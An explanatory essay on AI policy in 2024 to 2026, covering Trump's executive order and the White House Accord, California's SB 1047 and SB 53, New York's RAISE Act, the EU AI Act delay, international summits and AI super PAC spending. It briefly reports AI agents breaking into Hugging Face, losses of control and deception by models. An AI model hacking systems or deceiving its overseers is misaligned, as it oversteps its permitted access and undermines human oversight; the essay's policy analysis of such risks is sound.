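By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to worry security officials. Trump planned an order on the subject in May, postponed it and signed a weaker version on June 2. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier draft asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for 90 days before release. The final order reduced this to 30 days, a change Defense One covered in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

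In his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that America leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." But he also told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," and their developers can then choose to give the government early access. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

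Then came the July break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. On September 26, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised four kinds of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
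- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. But the signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

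The Accord was a concession to advocates of caution, because the administration accepted that frontier developers need outside checks. But the signatories made no promises about the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the Accord to the voluntary promises President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so part of the Accord required little change from them.

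There is little evidence yet of what the Accord has achieved. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access in October, but Amodei had promised this before he signed. On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits against the companies for allegedly coordinating to pace AI.

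### California's veto and the narrower laws that followed

States have been more willing to impose duties, but they have also retreated from their first plans. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill, which Y Combinator had organized startups to oppose. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

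Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also thought it might restrict useful innovation. A year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
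|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Required | Required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | None |
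| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and both have released their most capable models since SB 53 took effect. This counts against the fear that any law on frontier AI would drive developers away. It is weak evidence about the effects SB 1047 would have had, because SB 53 leaves out the duties that SB 1047's opponents feared most. The companies might also have grown faster without SB 53, although publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a model.

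The benefits of SB 53 are also hard to see so far. The law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed, though they must also report some kinds of deception by a model. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own. The law would probably do more if it required companies to search their records for incidents.

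New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the largest fine to $3 million and made the act more like SB 53. She signed it in December. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it slows innovation.

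Later laws restored one part of SB 1047, its auditing requirement. Illinois went beyond disclosure with SB 315, which requires safety audits. California's SB 813 originally proposed that state-approved private organizations certify AI models. Crowell & Moring describe Californian laws from autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. This process could fix a weakness of the White House Accord, which lets companies choose their own auditors, but its value will depend on how strict the validation is.

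### Europe postpones some of its rules

In the EU, the most influential version of the stagnation argument came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. His September 2024 report for the European Commission blamed much of Europe's slow growth on its weakness in advanced technology. He listed several causes, including a shortage of venture capital and a market still divided by national borders. He also counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks.

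Draghi criticized the AI Act as an example of the precautionary approach because it places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In September 2025 he also proposed pausing the act's next stage, which covers "high-risk" uses such as critical infrastructure and health, until officials better understood its drawbacks. The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

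The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Lawmakers also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They left in place the main duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

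Supporters of the amendment expect it to help European companies compete, while critics fear that people will go longer without protection from faulty or biased systems. It is too early to test either prediction. The delayed rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, which have little to do with extinction, so advocates of caution about frontier AI lost less than headlines about a weaker AI Act implied.

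### From safety to impact

The names of the international summits changed along with national policy. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

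The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (University of Arizona, 2025) describes how Emmanuel Macron, the French president and co-host in Paris, also promoted an optimistic vision based on innovation and investment. Adamson and Madhani (2025) nevertheless described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to control AI's risks. Deseret News (2025) noted that Vance declined to sign the summit's final statement. Britain declined too, partly because it thought the statement neglected national security.

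The change in language had some practical effect. Leaders spent less of the later meetings on catastrophic risk and obtained no new promises as specific as those from Seoul. But the technical work begun at Bletchley continued. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and kept testing frontier models. An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned to review the evidence on AI risks, published its second full report in February 2026.

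China's government presents development and security as goals to pursue together. In its 2023 rules on generative AI, it promised to give them equal weight. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that countries urgently needed more agreement on how to balance the two. He also proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. A month later, his government set a target for 90 percent of the country to use AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030.

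Chinese officials use the word "security" somewhat differently from Western advocates of caution. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values," so companies must prevent political criticism as well as dangerous behavior. The government has warned about losing control of AI but has not proposed stopping development for that reason. Its strict rules on public AI services therefore do not show that it would accept a limit on frontier research.

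### The money and the voters

In the United States, each camp financed its own network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's methods. Anthropic gave $20 million to Leading the Future's rival, Public First, in February 2026. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) reports what the two networks spent and how their congressional candidates did.

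| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (two races undecided at the time) | 10 |

Leading the Future had the better record, but it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so close races are a better test. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had results by the morning after the election. These groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Her figures include crypto industry spending, so they don't isolate the effect of AI money.

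Leading the Future's most famous victory may have hurt it. The network spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described how the AI groups changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

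One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee supported Darline Graham, who unexpectedly lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, so the national swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than the candidates' positions on AI.

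Politicians still interpreted the result as a verdict on the industry. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report that Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign." Donations did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

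Public opinion gives advocates of caution a clear advantage. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. Earlier polls found that voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. Both results may be accurate, because people can call AI a major factor when asked about it directly and still care more about prices or health care.

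In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked American adults whether they would accept slower progress in return for safety, which the exit poll did not cover. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. But Gallup didn't specify how long a delay might be or what people would lose, and someone who accepts slower progress on chatbots might object to a delayed cancer treatment. Gallup's poll also predates the incidents of 2026, which have probably made people more cautious.

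The new Congress will meet in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on releasing superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency can protect the public. Their bill comes closer than any other in Congress has to meeting the demands of the 2023 and 2025 open letters.

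The bill is unlikely to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Opponents of regulation have to win at only one of these stages, so techno-optimists can block federal laws even when most voters disagree with them.

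### Reasons and justifications

The arguments officials used are easier to identify than the ones that persuaded them. One test is whether their stated reasons also explain their other actions.

Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 is inconsistent with his later decision to sign SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 does too, and most of its duties apply to even fewer companies. The bills differ more in the burden they place on developers, which suggests that concern about innovation, or industry pressure, mattered more than the gap in coverage. Newsom could answer that a narrow law creates less of a false sense of security if it is presented only as a disclosure law. He had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations.

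The Trump administration's appeal to the race with China also conflicts with part of its record. Vance and the Action Plan argued that America must keep its lead, and the plan called for stronger controls on chip exports. Yet in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Some supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government that considered China's progress the main danger would have had good reason to restrict chips before it restricted state safety laws. The administration's opposition to regulation probably owes more to a general belief in free markets and to its ties with the industry than to the race with China.

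In Europe, Draghi's argument helps explain why leaders wanted to simplify the AI Act, but not which parts they postponed. They kept the computing threshold he criticized. They delayed the high-risk rules because the organizations writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and companies would have had to comply without knowing what would satisfy the law. Unclear requirements were part of the problem, as they were with American nuclear reactors. Concern about competitiveness made the delay popular, but the missing standards were a practical reason for it that even some supporters of the act could accept.

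The stagnation argument most clearly influenced the details of decisions. American officials who wanted to avoid burdening innovation cut early access to models from 90 days to 30, made federal oversight voluntary and removed bans on unsafe releases from state bills. But the argument did not persuade the Senate to stop states from regulating, and Newsom, Hochul and Trump still acted on frontier AI. Safety concerns seem to have been most persuasive when officials could point to a specific danger. Trump's June order followed advances in AI hacking, and the Accord followed actual break-ins. General warnings about extinction have helped put frontier AI on the agenda since Bletchley, but by early December 2026 no national government had used them to impose a pause or a limit on the pace of development.
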